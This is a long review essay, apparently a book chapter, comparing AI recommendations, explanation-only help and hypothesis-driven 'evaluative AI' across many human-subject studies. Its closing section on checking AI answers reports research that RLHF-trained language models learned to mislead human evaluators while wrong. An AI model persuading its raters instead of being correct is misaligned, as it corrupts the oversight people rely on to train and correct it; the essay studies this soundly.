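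The label seems to have worked mainly by getting people to follow the machine. With the label and heatmap, participants followed the machine's prediction on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews and contradicted it on the rest would be right 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13), which is nearly what the participants achieved. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in all five displays with a label, but the difference was significant in only two. They also followed the machine more when the display falsely gave the machine's accuracy as 50% than when it gave no figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

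Lai and Tan conclude that performance trades off against human agency, and that explanations can soften the trade-off, because people did almost as well with the label and a heatmap as with the label and a strong claim about accuracy. The performance claim is well supported, but they inferred agency from what each display contained without measuring it. A heatmap that makes people follow a label more often isn't obviously better for their agency than a sentence that does the same.

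In a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) first taught people the patterns the model had found. For example, the word "Chicago" suggests a fake review, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. Accuracy was about 60% with training alone. It was above 70% for trained participants who also saw words highlighted in red for fake and green for genuine, about the same as for those given stronger help. But the colours reveal much of the model's prediction, since a reader can see whether there is more red or green, so this result is only limited evidence for leaving out the label.

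### Choosing between meals

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used an easier task and also measured what people learned from it. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. They answered three questions on each of eight facts, the first without help, the second with whatever help the researchers were testing, and the third without help again. The 24 questions came in random order.

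The researchers measured improvement by normalized change, which expresses a gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

- if the score rises: (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)
- if the score falls: (later score − first score) / first score
- if the score stays the same: 0

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5, because they made half of the possible improvement, while someone who falls from 50% to 40% scores −0.2. The immediate gain compares answers to the second question about each fact with answers to the first, and learning compares answers to the third with answers to the first.

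Three experiments each compared one form of AI help with two baselines. In the low baseline, people learned only whether their answer was right, and in the high baseline they also read an explanation after answering.

| AI help | Participants | Immediate gain (low baseline) | Learning (low baseline) | Learning, high baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 (0.167) | 0.206 (0.189) | 0.325 |
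| Own decision first, then both | 268 | 0.391 (0.110) | 0.121 (0.157) | 0.354 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.422 (0.158) | 0.342 (0.138) | 0.320 |

Every form of help immediately improved decisions, but people learned more than in the low baseline only when they got the explanation alone. A replication with new participants confirmed both the immediate gain and the learning. Gajos and Mamykina had also expected people to learn when they decided before seeing the advice, and suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the advice instead of combining it with what they knew. With the explanation alone, someone who reads that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to find the milk in one of the meals and draw the conclusion.

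People learned about as much from the high baseline, which gave them the explanation and the right answer after they decided, as they did from the explanation alone. So an explanation can also teach after the decision if the right answer comes with it. In a clinic, unlike in a quiz, the right answer often isn't available at that point.

People who scored high in need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, learned more from the explanation alone. Their learning score was 0.388, compared with 0.255 for people low in the trait. The two groups learned about equally in the baselines, so leaving out the recommendation may widen the gap between them.

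The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, although participants had heard that it sometimes made mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. Each explanation also gave only the fact that favoured the correct meal, so anyone who connected it with the pictures had the answer. The participants were lay people whose choices had no consequences, and they answered the final questions only minutes after getting help.

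The three forms of help also can't be ranked by their immediate gains, because the gains come from separate experiments with different participants. Most participants in the first were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid online workers. The replication used only volunteers, so payment probably doesn't explain the learning. Still, none of the three experiments compared the same explanations with and without a recommendation.

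### When the AI makes mistakes

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. If that person wanted to become more flexible, the AI might explain a correct choice by saying that pilates supports flexibility. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was still true but irrelevant, such as that running would let the same person exercise at the highest intensity they could manage. The AI was right on 15 of 21 questions in the first experiment (316 participants) and on 11 of 15 in the second (964 participants).

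In the first experiment, explanations alone led to more over-reliance than any other form of help, including a recommendation with an explanation. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so the researchers tested it again in a second experiment. There, people low in need for cognition both learned more and over-relied more with explanations alone than with the recommendation added. Both results were only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers found no such pattern among people high in the trait. A comparison of all six forms of support found no significant effect on learning. The evidence is modest, but it does not support the idea that hiding a recommendation protects people from the machine's errors.

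Buçinca and colleagues had expected over-reliance to come from shallow thinking, but they now suggest that people can also think about an explanation, find it plausible and be misled by it. A wrong recommendation gives people something definite to disagree with. If a true but irrelevant statement misleads them, they have drawn the wrong conclusion themselves and may trust it for that reason.

The two studies' findings about who benefits can both be true. Gajos and Mamykina found that people who enjoy thinking learned more from explanations alone, while Buçinca and colleagues found a learning advantage over recommendations only for people who enjoy thinking less. People who enjoy thinking may learn more than others from an explanation, but they may also study it when a recommendation is present, so removing the recommendation would change little for them.

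People made the most accurate decisions when the form of help varied by question. The researchers trained a policy to choose the form, using answers from 142 earlier participants. The policy mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right, and often withheld help when the AI was wrong. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition answered 77% of questions correctly with this policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone. But the policy used the correct answers to determine whether the AI was right. A real system would have to estimate this, so it would improve accuracy less.

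### Keeping the recommendation but making people think

Designers can also try to make people think by withholding the recommendation only at first. Designs that interrupt the quick acceptance of advice are called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who had to wait for the recommendation, decide before seeing it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, and people high in need for cognition benefited more.

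People who decided first learned nothing about nutrition in Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment. Deciding first may make people stick to their own judgement without making them study the machine's explanations. Explanations alone had nearly the opposite effect in the exercise task, where some people learned more but resisted errors less. A hospital that wants fewer errors today may therefore need a different design from one that wants to train its doctors.

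Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. When help is available only on request, many people may not ask for it. In Buçinca and colleagues' first sample, people low in need for cognition asked to see the recommendation only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it.

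Another option is to hide part of the explanation. In the two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but because the suggestion was always shown, these studies do not test leaving it out. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions were more effective than no explanation but less effective than complete solutions. This is plausible for tasks like finding a path, where people can check a complete solution by adding up the distances.

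### Effects on skill

The meal and exercise tasks used lay people, but an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled masters, gives some evidence about experts. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes the experiment. At critical moments, players saw the best move in some games, saw only a flag that the moment was critical in others, and got no help in the rest. Players improved more at the critical moment when they saw the best move than when they saw the flag. But after seeing the best move, they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, whereas after a flag they played the following moves better. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of the best move from the flag alone, and weaker players got less.

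The chess program was extremely accurate, so its errors can't explain why its recommendations hurt players' performance. One player admitted to becoming lazy and no longer calculating. Another possible reason is that a strong move is often part of a plan, and a player who copies the move has to continue a plan they didn't think of. A doctor who adopts a recommended treatment might be in the same position when the patient reacts badly. This is a good argument for guidance where one decision leads to the next, as in intensive care, though a flag alone provides less than guidance would.

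Experiments with language models suggest that answers harm later performance more than hints do. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let people use GPT-5 on fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while those who had never had it solved 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI.

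People chose how to use the AI, so those who used it for hints may have been keener to learn, although the groups had similar scores beforehand. A randomized trial by Bastani and co-authors, which Liu and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided performance, but a version that supported them step by step partly prevented the harm.

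How long people work on a problem before getting help may affect their skill more than how often they get it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. Afterwards, people who had been able to get help for a small deduction took 112 seconds per unaided puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had help, with no difference in accuracy. Gains in skill correlated with the share of time people spent working before they asked for help, but not with the number of requests. This second result is only correlational, and it doesn't fit well with Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment, where everyone tried first and learned nothing extra from the AI. One difference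 between the studies is that Wu and colleagues revealed the correct solution after every puzzle.

People can sometimes learn from recommendations, even though they did not in the nutrition task. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised cancer diagnosis with an AI that showed them where a nodule was and how likely it was to be malignant. They later did better on unaided cases than novices who had practised without AI. The effect was smaller than in another experiment where the AI also pointed out diagnostic features. The researchers think the novices treated the scans and probabilities as labelled examples, much as a classifier does in training. The nutrition result therefore should not be generalised, especially to people who are practising and not just trying to get through their cases.

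Teaching can also conflict with accuracy in the short term. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse this mathematically for an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person can consider. The person may not yet know how much weight the most informative feature deserves. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time with a familiar test, but with a better, unfamiliar one is right 70% of the time for the first 20 cases and 85% after that. With the unfamiliar test, the doctor makes on average one fewer correct decision over the first 20 cases and one more in every ten afterwards, which makes up the loss by the 30th case. They show that the algorithm should choose more informative features the more weight it gives to future decisions, or the faster the person learns.

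Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week chess course in which more than 200 students received automatic tips at key moments, and some could also ask for help whenever they liked. Knowledge at Wharton reports learning gains of 30% for students who could ask and 64% for those who could not. This suggests that limiting help can preserve learning over months, but the course did not compare guidance with recommendations. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that whether cognitive forcing has lasting effects in professional work remains largely untested.

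### The cost of withholding a good prediction

The strongest objection to guidance is that it hides useful information. If a model is usually right, people who can't see its answer will make mistakes that the answer would have prevented, and the better the model gets, the more of these mistakes there will be. Accuracy with a recommendation is

m × a + (1 − m) × b

where m is the model's accuracy, a is the person's accuracy when the recommendation is right, and b is the person's accuracy when it is wrong. Take a = 90% and b = 40%, as in the earlier example of a trial, and suppose that people with guidance are right 82% of the time.

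| Model's accuracy | With recommendation | With guidance | Effect of hiding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 82% | +7 points |
| 84% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 82% | −5.5 points |
| 99% | 89.5% | 82% | −7.5 points |

With a 99% accurate model, showing people the recommendation also does 9.5 points worse than using the model alone. The objection therefore supports letting the model decide rather than just showing people its prediction.

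The table is based on the assumption that guidance doesn't improve along with the model. It probably would, since a better model should make fewer false statements, but that isn't guaranteed. When Lai and colleagues replaced their simple classifier with BERT, a neural language model, the machine's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 90.9%, but people did worse with BERT's explanations and tutorials than with the simple classifier's.

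Leaving out the recommendation has hurt performance much more in some tasks than in others. For hotel reviews, removing the label from the heatmap lowered performance by more than ten percentage points. In the meal task, people did well without the recommendation because the explanation left them only one easy step from the answer. Hiding a prediction seems to do the least harm when people can easily work it out from what remains. But the guidance then differs little from a prediction, except that people have to take the last step themselves.

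Newer experiments with language models also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the answer itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a language model's explanations did not make people more accurate at visual puzzles than the predicted answer alone. The researchers calculated that automating some of the cases would have done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), few people outperformed the AI whose predictions they saw, and persuasive explanations made this even less common.

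People can also take longer to decide when the recommendation is left out. Lai and Tan's participants spent 14.4 minutes on average when shown similar reviews without a label, compared with 8.3 minutes when shown the label and stated accuracy. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), when the AI was right, people who reported illegal content online decided faster with a conventional recommendation and explanation than with arguments for and against.

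### How well the replies hold up

The exercise experiments suggest that people catch fewer of the machine's errors when they see an explanation without the recommendation. These experiments are the most direct test of the claim that hiding the recommendation helps people catch errors. In the content-reporting study, however, arguments for and against improved how people handled errors, so the result may depend on whether the text gives people a reason to doubt the machine.

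A hospital can also use an AI's prediction to catch errors without showing it to the doctor who decides first. Berger (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, including ones on medical diagnosis and misinformation, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Berger attributes this to people having difficulty telling good advice from bad.

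Suppose that each person is right 78% of the time, the model 90%, and their errors are independent. The first person and the model are both right on 70.2% of cases and disagree on 27.6%. The second person settles 78% of the disagreements correctly:

0.702 + 0.276 × 0.78 ≈ 0.917

This beats both the model alone (90%) and the table's formula for a person with a recommendation (85%). It requires a second reader for more than a quarter of cases, and the gain shrinks if people and the model fail on the same cases, as they did with the wildlife photographs. Guidance could cause more of these shared failures, because a first doctor who reads text from the same model may adopt its mistake. The doctor's answer and the model's prediction will then agree, and no second reader will check the case. A hospital that wants this safeguard should give the first doctor no guidance, or get the guidance and the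 prediction from models that make different errors.

The claim that guidance preserves skill has better support. The nutrition result replicated, the exercise experiments partly agree with it, and the chess players did better on later moves after a flag than after a recommendation. But nobody has shown that guidance keeps doctors' skills from declining over months of work. And preserving skill makes up for lost accuracy only if people will need that skill, for example when the system fails or a case is unlike anything in its training data.

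The last reply is that the person knows things the model doesn't, such as what a patient said that morning. This could justify guidance even with a very accurate model, because a recommendation can discourage people from using what they know. The evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from the simulated emergency doctor who stopped considering the waiting time and the intensive-care doctors who checked a cue against a recent heart scan. The hotel, meal and exercise tasks can't test this reply because everything that mattered about a case was on the screen. A proper test would give people a relevant fact that the model lacks and compare how often they use that fact when they receive guidance and when they receive a recommendation.

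## Giving evidence for and against each hypothesis

Explanation-only support hides the model's answer, but the explanation is still only about that answer. A doctor who suspects heart failure gets no help in testing that idea if the model's hidden prediction is pneumonia. In hypothesis-driven support, the person chooses which possible answers to examine, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each one. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed this approach and called it "evaluative AI".

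### Miller's argument

Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives you an answer and then the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and lists points for and against it, but never offers an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence. This is weak evidence about software because the friends are imaginary, but the main argument comes from research on how people reason.

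The philosopher Charles Peirce described abductive reasoning, in which someone notices something puzzling, thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence for and against each, and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. Klein and co-authors found that expert decision makers do something similar, using intuition to narrow the options to a few and then checking these one by one. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

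In Miller's view, recommendations fit this process badly because the doctor must also judge whether the machine's reasoning is sound, and explanations mostly help with that second task. Delaying the recommendation doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor still gets evidence about only one option. Miller also thinks the machine should help experts test their intuition rather than suppress it, because an expert's first hunch is often good.

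Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It puts three of seven possible diagnoses in bold as likely. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding are evidence for it, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour are evidence against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma.

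The approach is meant for important decisions that a person is accountable for and that come up rarely enough to leave time for thought. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort. A doctor may also never think of the right diagnosis and so never ask about it. The shortlist in bold type is supposed to help, but it is itself a kind of prediction, and a doctor can easily overlook a diagnosis that isn't on it.

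### Weight of evidence

To list evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs a measure of how much each finding counts. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted one that the statistician I. J. Good had popularised. For a finding e and a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction, called a likelihood ratio, compares how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 gives a positive weight, which supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative weight. Because of the logarithm, the weights add:

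log odds after the findings = log odds before + sum of the weights

Suppose one patient in five with a certain set of complaints has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The scan shows an opacity, which appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, a ratio of 3. The patient has no fever, which is true of 40% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of the others, a ratio of 0.5.

| | Weight (natural log) | Log odds | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
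|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the findings | | −1.39 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Opacity | +1.10 | −0.29 | 0.75 | 43% |
| No fever | −0.69 | −0.98 | 0.375 | 27% |

The two weights add up to +0.41, so together the findings favour pneumonia, but the patient probably doesn't have it. If a display lists only the weights and not the starting odds, a reader can easily mistake "the evidence is in favour" for "the diagnosis is likely". Showing the starting odds may not be enough. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their display on ten people who work with machine learning, and seven struggled with prior probabilities, which took up a third of the tutorial. Most participants still answered correctly in the main task. Two made mistakes because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature.

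Adding the weights is valid only if each one accounts for the findings already counted. If a second finding describes the same opacity, it should add nothing, and the probability should stay at 43%. A system that treats the two findings as independent multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 69%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a general formula that avoids this double counting, but it requires estimates of how all the findings occur together. In practice, systems often assume the findings are independent.

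With more than two possible answers, "not h" covers very different conditions. Fever might favour pneumonia over heart failure but not over bronchitis. The method can therefore compare two specific hypotheses, or work in steps. In one example, the display first shows the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, then the evidence for flu over the other viral diseases.

### From weights to words

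The simplest way to put a weight of evidence into words is a verbal scale. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used seven grades, from decisive evidence against a hypothesis to decisive evidence in favour. Such a scale is nearly enough to write a sentence about a spreadsheet of symptoms, because every column already has a name. With an image, the system must first find something to name among the pixels.

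*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version of the skin-cancer tool that gives evidence for and against a diagnosis in two ways. The doctor uploads a close-up image of the lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. In the labelled version, the model looks for 12 concepts, such as "regular pigmentation" and "irregular streaks". It learned each concept from 50 images that contain it and 50 that don't. In the unlabelled version, the model finds recurring patterns by itself and numbers them. For "Feature 3", for example, the doctor sees the relevant part of the lesion marked, next to five earlier images with the same pattern, and has to work out what they have in common.

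Only the labelled version translates directly into guidance, for example "the regular pigmentation counts strongly against melanoma". But it is limited to its 12 concepts, whereas a numbered feature might be a pattern that nobody has named yet.

The model lost little accuracy when it had to base its diagnosis on a few concepts. With the best of three image networks, the original classifier had an F1 of 80.3, compared with 80.6 for eight numbered features and 79.5 for the labelled concepts. With another network, the labelled version lost four points. The test set had only 140 images, and the results varied by several points between runs. The researchers take the similar scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate. However, F1 measures only the final diagnosis, and a model can reach the right one through a concept that isn't in the image. No doctors tried the tool in this study.

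A language model can write the evidence instead, as in the conversational system of Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues. The text is more natural, but some of the evidence may be made up. Partly for this reason, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want users to be able to challenge every item.

### Two experiments with house prices

The best evidence for hypothesis-driven support comes from *Towards the New XAI*, in which Le and colleagues asked online participants whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each was. The model was right about six of the 12 houses.

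The first experiment had 302 participants in three groups. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. The explanation-only group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they didn't know which price range the weights were for. The hypothesis-driven group could switch between the weights for all three ranges. The Brier score in the table is the squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, so lower is better.

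| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either other group. It over-relied far less than the recommendation group and under-relied somewhat more. The differences in time were negligible.

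Le and colleagues don't report the share of correct answers, but it can be estimated from their reliance figures. They describe over-reliance as agreeing with a wrong prediction, but their formula counts any wrong answer on a house where the model was wrong. If they used the formula, people answered correctly for an estimated 54% of houses when they saw a recommendation, 52% when they saw only explanations, and 61% when they saw evidence on every option. If they counted only agreement, these figures are upper limits, because some people will have rejected the model's wrong answer and chosen another wrong one.

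The advantage depends on how often the model is wrong. On the same assumption, the hypothesis-driven group was right on 76% of the houses the model got right and 47% of those it got wrong, compared with 82% and 26% for the recommendation group. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the two groups would be equally accurate when the model was right about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the recommendation group would be right on 77% of houses and the hypothesis-driven group on 73%.

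In the second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained each choice in writing. People in the hypothesis-driven group used the evidence more often than the others. They also noticed when it was inconclusive. One participant wrote that both medium and low "could be viable" because the evidence for them was about equal. The explanation-only group often ignored the weights and judged by the features of the house. This helps explain why hiding the recommendation worked much worse here than in the meal task of Gajos and Mamykina, where each explanation pointed clearly to one meal.

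The written answers also revealed what the researchers call deceptive evidence. For one house, every weight for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

The experiment gives little evidence for the part of Miller's argument that is about control. Ratings of control, trust, mental effort and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the hypothesis-driven and recommendation groups. Since nobody did the task without help, the experiment also can't show that either form of help was better than none.

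### A test with no significant benefit

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, from late 2024, did include an unaided group. Its 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as education, age and whether the person ate meat. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates. The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features of a case. A language model turned the numbers into text, which the researcher added because people in a pretest did not understand bar charts like those in the house-price study.

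| Help | Participants | Brier score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 s |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the model alone scored 0.178. Evaluative AI had the worst average, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The scores are noisy because each person gave only four estimates. Even so, any benefit from evaluative AI is probably small, since a rough 95% interval for its effect compared with no help runs from 0.07 worse to 0.01 better.

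Many participants made limited use of the evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see it opened both sides for every case. Participants who had AI help also described their reasoning afterwards in less detail than those who had none. Unaided participants mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. The researcher suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

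### The hidden bias

In the newest of these experiments, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller looked for effects that an overall accuracy score would miss. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, which included misleading ones. The help came from GPT-4 outputs selected to be right 70% of the time. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it, and the analysis covered 290 people in five groups.

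Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell sets with the theme from sets without it. The groups did differ in their criterion (c), which measures how much evidence people needed before they said yes.

| Help | Change in criterion compared with no help | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
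| Recommendation and alternatives to explore | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

The hidden bias is that people with a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence, so they made a different mix of errors even though their overall performance was about the same. The shift was larger when the recommendation came with an explanation, and letting people explore alternatives did not remove it. With a recommendation, alone or explained, people's thresholds for saying yes also fell between practice and test. For a forensic analyst looking for suspects, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

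It is less clear that hypothesis-driven support prevents the bias. The estimated change with this support is −0.09, with a standard error of 0.06, so the true change could be zero or as large as the −0.19 estimated for a plain recommendation. Benk and Miller report no direct comparison of the two.

The recommendation may also have corrected some excessive caution, in which case "bias" is a misleading word for its effect. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say yes. Suppose that sensitivity is 1 and half the sets contain the theme. At a criterion of 1.16, people would find 25% of the themes and raise false alarms on 5% of the other sets, for an accuracy of 60%. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%, and accuracy to 64%.

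Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about such puzzles had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. But all the participants were lay people recruited online, so the finding may not apply to forensic analysts or radiologists.

### Why the results differ

A fourth experiment, in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, helps to explain the pattern. In it, 450 people reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the German legal provision that each post violated. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one post and wrong help on another. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right provision 74% of the time with arguments for and against, compared with 46% with a single recommendation. When the AI was right, they chose it 82% of the time with arguments for and against and 87% with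 a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Possible answers | Model right | Effect compared with a recommendation | Extra time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 3 | 50% | Better | None |
| *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* | Several | 50% | Better when the AI was wrong | 32 s (when the AI was right) |
| *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* | 2 | 75% | No significant difference | 11 s |
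| Benk and Miller | 2 | 70% | No significant difference in accuracy | 20 s |

The two experiments that found a benefit used a model that was wrong half the time, too often for practical use. The error rates in the house-price task imply that if the model had been right 75% of the time, as in the income task, participants would have been 68% accurate with either form of support. The experiments may therefore agree more than they seem to. By the same calculation, the two forms of support would lead to equal accuracy in the legal task if the model were right about 86% of the time. The difference in model accuracy doesn't explain why evidence behind buttons did no better than no help at all in the income task.

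The number of options probably matters too. If there are only two, any evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other, so examining the second adds nothing. Miller's approach should be most useful for tasks with more options, such as diagnosing a skin lesion that has seven possible diagnoses, but nobody has compared it with a recommendation on such a task.

Having to ask for the evidence may also reduce its benefit. In the income task, people who saw the evidence automatically scored better than those who had to click for it (0.185 against 0.230), although the difference could be due to chance. Unopened evidence can't be the whole explanation, because people who open nothing should do about as well as people without help, not worse. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about two thirds of participants opened all the source documents, and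 nearly everyone opened at least one per claim. The documents were on the same screen as the claim, and the explanations referred to them. Participants were also more confident in their decisions when they used the documents.

The remaining difference is how much effort each approach requires. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more thought and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The house-price participants took no longer when given evidence on every option, perhaps because even the recommendation group had six weights to read. Participants in the other three experiments did take longer, and a few extra seconds or minutes per case could determine whether a doctor with a full list of patients uses the system.

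### Whether the weights add up to a recommendation

If the options were equally likely to begin with, adding up the weights for each option and picking the largest total gives the classifier's answer. The options were equally likely in the house-price experiment, because Le and colleagues had balanced the three price ranges. Their instructions included an example in which all the evidence for "medium" was positive, so participants could be confident in choosing it. By the tests of leakage described earlier, a complete list of weights reveals the whole prediction.

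Some designs add up the evidence for the user. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues display the total weight next to the starting odds. Yin and colleagues propose that evaluative AI should rank the hypotheses, and they regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not a decision. In their example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at a strength of 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, at 0.31. A ranking with a clear winner is still a recommendation, though a tie like this one leaves the doctor something to decide.

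But people don't seem to add up weights as a classifier would. With evidence on every option, the house-price participants were wrong on 53% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 74% when they saw its answer. In the legal task, most people chose correctly even when the machine's wrong choice came with the strongest arguments and the alternatives often had only weak or placeholder text. A prediction seems to influence people less when they have to piece it together than when they read it directly, unless all the evidence points the same way, as it did for the house that everyone got wrong.

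A designer could hide the total by giving every option the same number of arguments on each side, but this would mislead people whenever the evidence is one-sided. ConfGuide's arguments for and against may have misled the simulated doctors about collapsed lungs in this way.

Even when the weights reveal the prediction, they let the user correct it. Le and colleagues multiply each weight by an importance factor that the user can set to zero. Their example is dense hair in a skin image, which may carry a large weight although a clinician knows it is irrelevant. Yin and colleagues go further and represent the evidence as a network of arguments, in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. A doctor could change the strength of one link and see how the ranking of treatments changes. One of their principles for such a system is that new evidence in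 favour of a hypothesis should never lower its rank. They don't know whether existing methods keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly, and have not tested the idea with users.

In the pneumonia example, the absence of fever lowered the probability from 43% to 27%. A doctor who knows that the patient took paracetamol an hour earlier can disregard that finding and go back to 43%, which might be enough to justify treatment. Given only the 27%, the doctor might suspect it was too low but couldn't tell by how much.

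## Guidance for people who check claims and AI answers

A professional fact-checker could use the same kinds of support as a doctor. An assistant can say that a claim is false, or it can supply the material the checker needs to reach a verdict. When the claims come from an AI system, this choice can also affect training, because developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters consistently miss a type of error, training can reward the model for making it.

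*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows that models trained with RLHF learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers instead increased correctness, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On questions with one right answer, these models were not rewarded for explaining their answers well, and evaluators often marked the answers "unsure".

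The problem gets worse as answers get harder to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge models' answers reliably. One remedy is to give raters an AI assistant, an approach called scalable or amplified oversight. But if raters simply copy the assistant's verdicts, their ratings repeat its mistakes, and paying them does nothing to improve the results.

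### Passages or explanations

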